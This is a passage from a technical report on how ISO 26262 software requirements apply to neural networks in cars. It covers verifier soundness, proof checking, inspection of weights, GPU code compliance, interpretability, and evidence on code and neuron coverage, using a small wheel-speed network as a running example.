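Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94. Agate, a new tool, had 955, mainly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These totals combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples. They also leave out some false proofs, because the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

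On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the questions for which a search found a counterexample, so even a tool that always answered "proved" would have done well. ACT had ten answers rejected on other benchmarks, and the competition results don't establish whether its 77 additional proofs here are correct.

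A tool can also report a property as "verified" without proving it. SobolBox, for instance, samples the network and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation near the extreme outputs. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. They might serve as evidence for semi-formal verification, but they don't meet the definition of formal verification.

Qualification could rest on testing the tool or on showing that people developed it carefully. Vibecheck tested well, coming second with no rejected answers, but showing careful development would be difficult. Two researchers created it in about two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and an assessor would find little of the development record that safety standards normally expect.

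### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Proving that a mature verifier has no bugs would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output a proof for a much simpler program to check. For Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, the proof contains the tree of case splits and, for each final case, shows that the linear constraints contradict each other. It does this using the Farkas lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are non-negative numbers by which they can be multiplied and then added to give an obvious falsehood.

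In the wheel-speed example, the case x1 ≥ x2 gives y = x1 − x2. A violation would have to satisfy these three inequalities:

x1 ≤ 1

−x2 ≤ 0

x2 − x1 < −1.5

Adding the lines gives 0 < −0.5, which is false. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, all of which are 1 here. The checker only has to add the lines, do the same for the other case, and confirm that the two cases cover every input.

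An independent checker could also make tool qualification easier. If the checker would catch any false proof, the team can argue for a lower confidence level for the verifier and concentrate on qualifying the small checker. The checker must then be trustworthy, but the one built into Marabou uses rounded arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Researchers therefore wrote another in Imandra, a language in which they could prove the checker correct.

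This was still the only formally verified checker for network proofs, according to *PICID* (2025), and it could handle only small networks because it lacked basic optimisations that verifiers rely on. *PICID* extends Marabou to produce proofs in a standard format for which checkers already exist. The proofs are also very large. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks them by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a simplified network, then proving that the simplified network allows every output the original can produce.

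The competition doesn't require such proofs yet, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. For a network the size of VGG16, a team at ASIL D would have to trust the verifier's answer. Running a second verifier would catch some errors, but the team should choose one built on different code. SuperSimple, for example, calculates its bounds using a library from the developers of α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could make both tools report the same false proof.

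## Can inspection, coding rules and static analysis be applied to learned weights?

Much of Part 6 assumes that a person or a tool can find mistakes by reading the program. Table 7 of the 2018 edition lists walk-through, inspection, pair programming, control flow analysis, data flow analysis and static code analysis. Table 1 lists topics for coding guidelines, and Table 6 lists ten design principles for software units, such as limited use of pointers and no recursion.

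A neural network gives a reviewer two different things to read. For the wheel-speed comparison, both fit into a few lines of C:

```
float wheel_diff(float x1, float x2)
{
    static const float w[6] = {1.0f, -1.0f, -1.0f, 1.0f, 1.0f, 1.0f};
    float h1 = fmaxf(0.0f, w[0] * x1 + w[1] * x2);
    float h2 = fmaxf(0.0f, w[2] * x1 + w[3] * x2);
    return w[4] * h1 + w[5] * h2;
}
```

The array w holds the learned weights, and everything else is inference code. The function follows all ten principles in Table 6. If training sets the first weight to 0.98, it still follows all ten, but some of its outputs are wrong.

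The table below applies each group of methods to the two parts separately. The verdicts on the weights largely follow Salay and Czarnecki.

| Methods (2018 table) | Purpose | Inference code | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through, inspection (7) | Colleagues find mistakes by reading | Applies | Only for tiny networks |
| Pair programming (7) | A second person catches mistakes during writing | Applies | Empty, because nobody writes the weights |
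| Control flow analysis (7) | Finds unreachable code and wrong sequences | Applies | Empty, because the weights contain no sequence of steps |
| Data flow analysis (7) | Finds values that are unset or never used | Applies | Can find unused neurons, but not wrong values |
| Static code analysis (7) | Finds typical bugs without running the program | Applies | Can find damaged or missing numbers |
| Coding guideline topics (1) | Keep code readable and exclude risky constructs | Apply | Mostly empty |
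| Unit design principles (6) | Prevent faults and keep units easy to understand | Apply, with difficulty on graphics processors | Mostly empty or trivially met |

### Coding guidelines and design principles

C allows many constructs that easily lead to mistakes. *A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021) explains that the main safety standards therefore require or strongly recommend a restricted subset of the language for critical programs. The most widely used subset is MISRA C. Many large networks run on graphics processors. Qt's *Axivion for CUDA* notes that NVIDIA has guidelines for safety-critical programming in CUDA C++, its own language for these processors.

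None of this restricts a list of numbers. Salay and Czarnecki name three guideline topics that could at least make a model easier to understand: low complexity, unambiguous diagrams and naming conventions. In the wheel-speed network, h1 could be called "left faster" and h2 "right faster", but only because someone has already worked out what the two neurons do. In a large trained network, engineers could use a naming convention to record what they had learned about the neurons, but they would need another way to learn it.

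The 2011 edition names eight goals for the design principles in Table 6, including correct data flow, simplicity, readability and testability. Salay and Czarnecki consider all eight relevant to machine learning, but find that the ten principles do little to achieve them for a trained model. They call the lack of accepted principles for models a gap in safety assurance.

A list of weights trivially meets most of the ten principles, because it has a fixed length, every entry has a value, and there are no jumps, pointers or recursion. Meeting them means little, however. For example, the list literally satisfies the ban on hidden data flow because it includes every connection in the network, but a reader still can't tell what information passes along those connections.

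One principle in Table 6, the ban on implicit type conversions, is of some use for learned weights. If developers convert the weights to a lower-precision number format for the vehicle's chip, an explicit, documented conversion would help a reviewer notice that the weights in the car differ from the ones the developers tested.

### Reading and analysing the weights

A reviewer who knows the formula |x1 − x2| would spot the 0.98 among the six weights, but this approach doesn't scale. VGG16, the image network from the verification competition, has 138 million parameters, and reading them at one per second without breaks would take more than four years. It would also reveal very little, since a weight is only right or wrong in combination with the others.

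Reviewers of ordinary code save time by reading only the lines that changed, but that doesn't work after retraining because retraining can change every weight and even reorder the neurons. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them if each neuron keeps its connections.

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) states that certification is meant to establish that the specification is valid and that the implementation is correct and understandable. With neural networks, it is difficult to trace each requirement to a piece of the implementation. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, propose other traces instead, including some for the trial and error of developing a network.

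Inspection and pair programming seem reasonable for the data requirements, the labelling instructions and the training script, since people write all three and colleagues can review them. A script that swaps two labels will produce bad weights however carefully anyone reviews the inference code. But a correct script doesn't guarantee good weights, so these reviews supplement testing and can't replace an inspection of the weights.

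Control flow analysis works well on the inference code, but it doesn't show how the network makes decisions. In an ordinary program, the decision to brake might be an "if" statement that the analysis can find. The wheel-speed function has no such statement, because it performs the same steps for every pair of readings and its behaviour depends on which neurons are above zero. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that tools could extract something like control flow from a decision tree and data flow from a neural network.

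Data flow analysis could find some faults. Suppose training set the last weight to 0, so that the network computed only ReLU(x1 − x2). A tool could report that the network calculates h2 but never uses it, and an engineer would discover that the controller misses any skid in which the right wheel turns faster. But the tool would report nothing about the weight of 0.98. Large networks can also contain many harmless unused neurons, so most such reports might be false alarms.

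The closest thing in Part 6 to a list of weights is calibration data, the parameter values that engineers set separately from the program. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium lists three mechanisms from Annex C for detecting unintended changes in such data: plausibility checks, redundant storage and error-detecting codes. They would suit learned weights well. An error-detecting code could catch a memory fault in the car that changed a weight from 1 to 0.98, but it would miss a training error that produced 0.98 in the first place, because the developers would calculate the code from the wrong value.

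### Bringing inference code up to the standard

Part 6 can in principle be applied to inference code, but much existing code was not written with the standard in mind. *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262 Software Guidelines* (Tabani, 2019) assessed Apollo, a widely used driving framework, against many of the standard's recommendations on design, implementation and testing, partly quantitatively and partly qualitatively. It notes that much driving software comes from the mainstream market and was not designed for cars or any other critical use.

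Companies can fix this kind of problem with enough work. *How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL-D* (Pangercic, 2021) describes how Apex.AI obtained certification at the highest level for its version of ROS 2, an open-source robotics framework written in C++. The company found that the process also improved the quality of the code. The same rules apply to inference libraries.

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. *Towards functional safety compliance of matrix–matrix multiplication for machine learning-based autonomous systems* (2021) rewrote a matrix multiplication function to follow the programming practices that safety standards recommend. It also added checksums, numbers calculated from the data to reveal errors while the program runs. The paper ran the function on a small ARM processor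 core and adapted it to a faster Intel processor, then measured the loss of speed and the share of errors that the checksums caught.

Compliance is harder to achieve on graphics processors. *Analysis of GPU Memory Allocation Characteristics* (Rodriguez, Yarza and colleagues, 2025) lists three obstacles to certification: the processors' undisclosed inner workings, the frequent use of pointers, and memory that programs request while running. The last two conflict with principles in Table 6.

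The study extends XeroZerox, a tool that handles a program's memory requests. On a first run, the tool records how much memory the program asks for. On later runs, it reserves a single block at start-up and serves every request from that block. Developers can then bound the time and memory needed without rewriting the program. However, 13 of the 23 general-purpose test programs produced errors or crashed on the embedded computer, so the measurements cover only the other ten.

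In *Safety-Oriented GPU Programming via Language Restriction*, Rodriguez, Pedernales and colleagues (2026) measured how much restricting the programming language slows GPU code. They generated GPU code from a model, translated it into the more portable language SYCL, and automatically removed or replaced constructs that conflict with ISO 26262. The final code took 1.7 to 2.1 times as long to run as the original on a desktop computer and 1.7 to 1.9 times as long on an embedded one. Dividing out the slowdown from translation leaves a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7 from the restrictions.

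The test program was an image filter for lane detection, not a neural network, so the slowdown for a network could differ. If it were similar, a detector that could process at most 30 images a second would drop to between 15 and 18. Rodriguez and colleagues also say that their workflow is not yet fully compliant. Their references to the standard need checking, because they cite row 1h of Table 1 for avoiding dynamic memory, but the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium gives that row as naming conventions and lists the rule on dynamic objects in Table 6.

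Another option is to avoid the graphics processor. ACETONE, a tool for aircraft software, generates plain C code from the description of a trained network. The code performs the operations in the description, and its outputs match those of the training software to within rounding error. It is also predictable enough for engineers to estimate its longest possible running time, which matters for a braking function as much as for an aircraft.

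The original ACETONE tool produced code for one processor core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over several. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues treat each layer as a task that starts only when its inputs are ready and then runs without interruption, and they fix the schedule before generating the code. Many networks are a simple chain of layers, with nothing to run in parallel unless the user first splits some layers. They target small and medium-sized networks, partly because the board's memory limits the size of the model. Their method could suit a battery estimator, but a large camera network might need faster hardware.

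### Software verifiers on network code

Even readable inference code can contain faults that reviewers are unlikely to notice. SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU, is x / (|x| + 1). Mathematically, it never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A network that is required to be monotonic could therefore violate that requirement through rounding alone.

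Tools that check C programs take rounding into account, so they can find faults caused by it. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) points out that verifiers built for neural networks can't prove that the implementation is free of software faults. It therefore provides test problems in plain C, with known answers, for ordinary software verifiers.

In a larger version, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight leading verifiers on 912 problems, from single functions like SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on about 86%, so roughly one in five verdicts was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions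 they lacked made little difference.

The low score means that a team can't yet rely on these tools to prove that a whole network behaves correctly as implemented. This doesn't show that static analysis fails on inference code in general, because the benchmark problems are harder than its usual tasks, such as finding an uninitialised variable. Most of the tools improved considerably after the first version of the benchmark came out, and the main software verification competition has included the new version since its 2026 edition.

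### Interpretability and after-the-fact explanations

Poor interpretability is the second of Salay and Czarnecki's two obstacles and the reason for their verification score of 0.26. It affects some types of model more than others. In a Bayesian network that forecasts the weather, for example, each node can represent a concept such as temperature or type of precipitation, so a meteorologist could review the connections. Models that can represent more complicated functions are usually harder to interpret.

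The proposed requirement MLMS1 would require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify anything less interpretable in the safety case. The dry-road classifier that Burton and colleagues studied is a good example because it has a single prototype that can be inspected. For recognising pedestrians, a simpler model may miss more people, and the team would have to weigh that against the benefit of being able to interpret it.

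When a task needs the accuracy of a deep network, developers can try to explain the network after training. One approach is to extract a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the network. Reviewers can read the tree, but this is not a review of the network itself. If the two agreed on 99% of images, they would still differ on 1,080 images an hour from a camera taking 30 a second, and the network's dangerous errors could be among them.

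Other methods explain one answer at a time, some of them in ordinary language. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations that describe how the model actually reached its answer from justifications, which a system learns from the way people would defend the same answer. Suppose a detector has learned to report a pedestrian wherever it finds a zebra crossing. A system trained on human explanations might still write that the image shows a person with two legs and a head, because people give reasons like that. Salay and Czarnecki therefore rule out justifications as evidence.

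A heat map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's output. It might show that the detector depends on the crossing. But if the map highlights the pedestrian's legs, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the network responded to their shape, their colour or their contrast with the road.

LIME, a widely used explanation method, hides parts of an image, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Salay and Czarnecki suggest it for checking that the features a model uses are causally related to the output. This fits poorly with their demand for explanations of the model's internal process, because LIME does not examine the weights and is closer to a series of tests on variations of one image than to an inspection.

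An accurate explanation can fail to reveal a fault, as the wheel-speed network illustrates. For readings of 0.8 and 0.5, raising the first reading by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, and raising the second lowers it by the same amount. The correct network and the faulty one that computes only ReLU(x1 − x2) both behave this way, so their explanations are identical. For readings of 0.5 and 0.8, the faulty network responds to neither change, which would expose the fault, but an ordinary test with the same readings would also expose it.

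Researchers have not closed this gap for large networks. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies language models, shifted its focus away from fully explaining networks in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. This is only indirect evidence about pedestrian detectors, which differ from language models. But an inspection at ASIL D would need something close to a complete account, because a reviewer who understands only part of a network can't rule out a fault in the rest.

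Partial explanations are still useful for testing. MLTE1, another requirement proposed by Salay and Czarnecki, would have developers check why each test passed or failed. A pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings would pass every test in which the pedestrian is on one. If the explanations show this reliance, the developers know to collect images of people stepping out between parked cars.

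## What do unit tests and code coverage show about a network?

Salay and Czarnecki give testing a score of 0.97, meaning that developers with a specification can use nearly every recommended testing method on a network. The score measures only whether they can carry out a method. To be useful, a passed test must also give evidence about untested inputs, and it gives much less for a network than for a program.

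### Which test methods carry over

Table 7 of the 2018 edition includes five kinds of unit test, and Table 8 lists four ways of choosing test cases.

| Method | What changes for a network |
|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | Testers can check only the partial specification and inputs that someone has labelled |
| Interface test | Nothing |
| Fault injection test | Testers alter weights instead of program variables |
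| Resource usage test | Nothing |
| Back-to-back test | Testers compare two versions of the network instead of a design model and its code |
| Analysis of requirements | Many of the requirements describe data instead of behaviour |
| Equivalence classes | One test no longer represents its whole class |
| Boundary values | Nobody knows where the network's own boundaries are |
| Error guessing | Testers guess at gaps in the data instead of programmers' slips |

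An interface test on the wheel-speed network would check, for example, that the other software scales the readings to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network. Resource usage tests measure running time and memory. These tests can be easier for a network than for a program, since many networks perform the same operations for every input.

Salay and Czarnecki consider the back-to-back test inapplicable because nobody writes a network's weights from a design model. Developers can still use it to compare the network before and after converting its weights for the vehicle's chip.

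Fault injection needs the most adaptation, because the tester has to corrupt weights instead of variables. The wheel-speed network has six weights of 32 bits each, so a tester could try all 192 single-bit flips. Flipping the lowest bit of the first weight changes it from 1 to about 1.0000001, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the sign bit changes it to −1, and the controller then misses every skid in which the left wheel turns faster.

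The image network VGG16 has more than 4 billion such bits. Henriksson called the method uninformative because of this scale, though testing a random sample could still show roughly how often a flipped bit matters. The test concerns memory faults and the car's defences against them. It can't reveal a bad weight that came from training, because the tester assumes the trained weights are correct.

Part 6 also requires the test environment to resemble the car as closely as possible. Salay and Czarnecki consider this more important for a network than for a program, since a network can learn incidental features of its training environment. If the training camera had a slightly different angle from the one in the car, test images from the training camera would not expose any resulting errors.

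### Why one test no longer represents a class

An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the software should treat alike. Testers of ordinary code try one or two members and assume that the rest behave the same way. This is reasonable because the same few lines usually handle the whole class, so a mistake in them tends to show up whichever member the tester picks.

For the wheel-speed comparison, "left wheel faster" is an obvious class of inputs. Suppose the first weight is 0.98 and the requirement allows an error of 0.01. Readings of 0.4 and 0.3 give an error of 0.008, so the test passes. Readings of 0.8 and 0.5 belong to the same class, run the same code and activate the same neuron, but they give an error of 0.016. The network fails the requirement when the left reading exceeds 0.5, a value that appears in no requirement.

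Testing by class works less well for networks that process camera images, because changes too faint for a person to see can alter the answer. A tester can define a class such as "adult, daylight, 20 metres" and collect images for it, but a correct answer on one image doesn't justify much confidence about another in the same class.

A few tests are enough for a class in which both the network's output and the right answer are linear functions of the inputs. A ReLU network's output is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. In the correct wheel-speed network, this holds for all readings with x1 ≥ x2, which form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The right answer, x1 − x2, is linear there too, so the error is also linear. A linear function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so three tests are enough to check the whole triangle. The same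 argument applies to the other half of the square, which shares two of those corners. The four tests (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) therefore prove that the network is correct for every pair of readings.

Boundary value analysis would suggest the same four tests. But the classes that make them sufficient come from the weights rather than the requirements. Even a network with 300 neurons can have far too many on/off combinations to test. For a pedestrian detector, there is also no formula for the right answer to compare with the network's output.

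Boundary tests are useful in ordinary code partly because programmers often write "less than" where they mean "less than or equal to". A trained classifier also has boundaries, but their positions depend on the training examples rather than on a comparison that a programmer wrote. Error guessing works better for networks, because an experienced tester who suspects that the data contains few wheelchair users at night can photograph some.

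Setting aside part of the collected images as a test set doesn't avoid the problem, because the set can have the same gaps as the rest of the data. In a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Sahu and Carlan argue that performance on such a set is therefore weak evidence in a safety argument. They add that ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, requires data that approximates the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting it.

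### One test with full code coverage

Part 6 requires developers to measure structural coverage to find out whether the tests are complete and whether the code does anything it shouldn't. Table 9 lists three measures for software units:

- Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests have run.
- Branch coverage is the share of branches taken. For an "if" statement, the tests must make the condition both true and false.
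- MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) also requires tests to show the separate effect of each condition in a decision.

Suppose a program brakes if the wheel speeds differ and the car is moving. Three tests achieve MC/DC: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

A programmer writes each statement in ordinary code for some purpose, so if the tests don't execute one, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the statement shouldn't be there.

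To apply these measures to the wheel-speed network, suppose the inference code computes ReLU with an "if" statement:

```
float relu(float z)
{
    if (z > 0.0f) return z;
    return 0.0f;
}
```

The network calls this function once for each of its two neurons. A single test with readings of 1 and 0 makes z equal 1 in the first call and −1 in the second, so it runs every statement and takes both branches. Since the decision has only one condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC.

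The faulty network whose last weight is 0 misses every skid in which the right wheel turns faster. For readings of 1 and 0, it still outputs the correct answer, 1, so the developers would have a passed test and 100% coverage by all three measures. A test can also miss the weight of 0.98, because readings of 0 and 1 also give full coverage and that network's output for them is exactly right.

Code coverage is no more informative for a larger network, because the same loops process all the weights. A single photograph would usually turn some neurons on and leave others off, which is enough to cover the code for a network with 138 million parameters. Coverage measures are still useful for testing the inference code itself, where they can reveal, for instance, an error handler that no test has triggered.

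Salay and Czarnecki point out that branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to a decision tree, another type of trained model. The tree's branches are learned, whereas the branch in the ReLU function is the same in every network. Borg and colleagues see model-based development as a precedent for an exemption, since some of the standard's process requirements already don't apply to it.

### Counting neurons instead of statements

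In 2017, the creators of DeepXplore, a tool for testing networks, proposed measuring how many neurons the tests activate:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test / all neurons

The tester chooses the threshold t. DeepXplore uses the measure to generate new tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task, modifies an image, for example by changing the lighting, and keeps the result if at least one of the networks gets it wrong. Disagreement between the networks can show that one of them is wrong even if nobody has labelled the new image.

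On the wheel-speed network, neuron coverage is better than code coverage. With t = 0, readings of 1 and 0 activate only the first of the two hidden neurons, so coverage is 50%. To reach 100%, the tester has to add a test in which the right wheel is faster, such as 0 and 1. If the last weight is 0, this test clearly reveals the fault because the output is 0 instead of 1.

In large networks, full coverage can be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour could still be found after that. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues measured coverage in a network that steers a car, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and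 1. The same road images covered 78% of its neurons with a threshold of 0 but only 0.7% with a threshold of 0.75. A requirement for 80% coverage would therefore mean almost nothing without a threshold, and no hazard analysis specifies what the threshold should be.

Later measures are finer. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside the expected range. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. The best known of their four criteria, sign-sign coverage, treats a neuron as a decision and each neuron in the previous layer as a condition. For every such pair, the tester needs two inputs. Going from one input to the other must change the on/off state of both neurons, but of no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer.

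*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an early version of this work, proves that neuron coverage is the weaker criterion. If a neuron counts as on when its output is above zero, three tests give the wheel-speed network full sign-sign coverage, with readings of (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). Going from the first test to the second switches on the first hidden neuron, and going from the first to the third switches on the second hidden neuron. Both changes also switch on the output.

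A network with the weight of 0.98 passes all three tests. Its largest error is 0.008, for readings of 0.4 and 0. Every coverage measure of this kind records which neurons switched, so it can miss this fault, which makes an output slightly too low without necessarily changing which neurons are on.

Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of work. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, they form a million pairs, and the tester has to find two suitable inputs for each pair.

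### Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more faults

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, questioned the early evidence for these measures. Earlier researchers had seen coverage rise when they generated adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the network gets them wrong. Li and colleagues found these examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. They concluded that the earlier researchers had probably found faults because they were searching for adversarial examples, not because coverage was high.

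Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples to also spread activity more evenly across the neurons, which raised coverage. They produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, including two that steer cars, and measured the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network.

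Eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both for the same handwritten-digit recognition network, and 33 were negative. No correlation for the two steering networks was higher than 0.30.

The design probably makes coverage look somewhat worse than it is. The search had to both fool the network and spread the activity, and these aims compete. Without the second aim, 65% of the images fooled the network on average, but only 35% did when that aim had the greatest weight. The results are therefore good evidence against generating tests by maximising coverage, and Harel-Canada and colleagues read them this way too. They are weaker evidence about the coverage of tests that developers collected in other ways.

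In two studies, test sets with higher coverage did not reliably reveal more faults or contain more adversarial images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that groups of test inputs revealed, and rarely found a significant correlation. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested sign-sign coverage in a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images for one network. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage.

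However, the share of adversarial images is a questionable test of whether coverage is useful. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug covers less than a broad suite that triggers none, and people don't conclude from this that coverage is useless. Likewise, a test set containing only edge cases could reveal many faults but have low coverage.

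Kim and colleagues mainly criticize Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023 that needs no threshold. It adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, and vary together, across the tests. They show that extra tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite can't be worse. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when it has tested enough.

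The most recent study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), compared coverage on inputs that made transformer language models fail with coverage on inputs that contained only noise. The failures added 0.32% more coverage than the noise did, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced less than 5% more adversarial inputs. Coverage was better at measuring variety, rising as expected with input diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and with the range of categories in 30. The numbers may not apply to a camera network because the study tested language models, but the result fits the earlier findings on images.

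A carmaker could therefore use neuron coverage as a low-effort check for test images that are too similar to one another. The argument for reporting it in place of statement or branch coverage is much weaker. When coverage of ordinary code is low, developers work out which input would reach an unexecuted line and what should happen when it runs. An inactive neuron has no stated purpose, so they would have to search for an image that activates it.

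Images from such a search may be too unnatural to use as tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how natural their images looked, and higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 results. Salay and Czarnecki want any test added to increase coverage to meet the same data requirements as the rest of the data set. Many of these images would probably not meet them, and a network's mistake on an image that no camera could record is weak evidence of how it will perform on the road.

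### Separate tests for data, training and deployment

*A Systematic Approach to Enhancing ISO 26262 with Machine Learning-Specific Life Cycle* (Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke, 2024) bases testing on the development process instead of the structure of the network. It adds three phases to ISO 26262 for preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase has defined inputs, required properties for its output, and test methods for checking those properties.

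In SCSC (2025), a newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Iyenghar summarises work that matches test methods to properties including completeness, consistency, robustness, explainability and the handling of uncertainty. The methods come from ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, on testing AI systems, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. Iyenghar and her co-authors assigned each method to the phases it suits and gave it a rigour level, R1 or R2, following a scheme in IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. Their tables show which methods support which property at ASIL A and B.

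It makes sense to treat training and deployment as separate phases, because the trained model is often only a prototype that developers must adapt to the vehicle's hardware. In the wheel-speed example, a completeness check during data preparation could reveal that no training example has the right wheel moving faster. Tests after deployment could catch a weight that changed during conversion, which tests of the trained model alone would miss.

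The rigour levels address Radlak and colleagues' criticism that the Waterloo count ignored how effective each method is. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) explains that a team can reach a higher ASIL if its test methods are more effective at achieving the required properties. But Iyenghar and colleagues relied on expert judgement to choose both the properties and the two documents that supply the methods. Experts had also favoured neuron coverage, because it resembles code coverage, before the experiments raised doubts about it.

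There is little evidence from practice so far. CARIAD, the Volkswagen software company where Gracic and Pawelke work, reports that development teams at Volkswagen already use the method. One developer says it exposed gaps in the selection of training data, and another expects it to reduce later testing in the vehicle. The company gives no figures for faults found or missed. The method only goes up to ASIL B, with higher levels left for future work, so it has no recommendations yet for an ASIL D function such as braking a single wheel.

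## Do modularity and limited complexity make sense for a single large network?

Part 6 requires developers to design an architecture before they write or test a software unit. The architecture divides the software into components and describes how they interact. ISO (2018) lists nine design principles in Table 3, recommends them all at every ASIL, and highly recommends them all at ASIL D. The principles should make the architecture comprehensible, consistent, simple, verifiable, modular, encapsulated and maintainable.

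Salay and Czarnecki treated each network as a single unit. They discussed only fault tolerance from the architecture clause and did not assess the design principles. Whether a network can follow these principles has become a pressing question now that some carmakers let a single network do most of the driving.

Four of the nine principles (scheduling, interrupts, memory isolation and management of shared resources) concern how programs share a processor. They apply to the inference code as they do to any other program. The other five concern how developers divide the software. ISO states the purposes for the table as a whole, so the last column below gives the usual engineering reasoning for each principle.

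| Principle | A | B | C | D | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical structure of components | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | People can understand the software one level at a time |
| Restricted size and complexity of components | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Reviewers and testers can examine each component thoroughly |
| Restricted size of interfaces | + | + | + | ++ | Few values pass between components, so developers can check them |
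| Strong cohesion within each component | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Each component has one job, so a requirement belongs in one place |
| Loose coupling between components | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | A change or fault in one component has little effect on the others |

These entries are alternatives, and according to a footnote, "restricted" means as small as other design considerations allow. Table 3 therefore doesn't forbid a very large component. The requirement that the table supports is harder to avoid, because the architecture must have all seven characteristics at every ASIL.

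### Complexity limits that any network can meet

Companies usually turn "restricted" into numbers. For example, MathWorks, which makes the modelling tool Simulink, and five automotive companies published limits under which a model should have fewer than 500 elements and a cyclomatic complexity of 30 or lower. *Planning Software Architecture and Modeling Patterns for ISO 26262 Compliance*, by Groß, Moore and Lee of MathWorks, cites these limits.

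Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple routine, it is the number of decisions plus one, so the ReLU function written with one "if" has a complexity of 2. The code for a whole layer adds a few loops around that "if", and the number of loops doesn't depend on the number of neurons. The inference code for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, could easily have a complexity below 30.

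The number of elements depends on how an engineer draws the network. VGG16 has a few dozen elements and passes if each layer is one block, but it exceeds the limit by a factor of about 276,000 if each parameter is one block. Groß and colleagues warn of a similar problem in ordinary models, where a single chart can count as one block and still have a very high cyclomatic complexity. They recommend looking at several measures together, but a network drawn layer by layer scores well on both element count and cyclomatic complexity.

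ISO also lists warning signs, some of which suit networks better than branch counts do because they describe the effects of complexity. These include too many requirements on one design element, difficulty in showing that error detection is complete, and software that only a few experts can understand. A pedestrian detector shows the last two signs, and even experts find its weights obscure. A network that does all the driving also has too many requirements on one element.

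### Layers are not components

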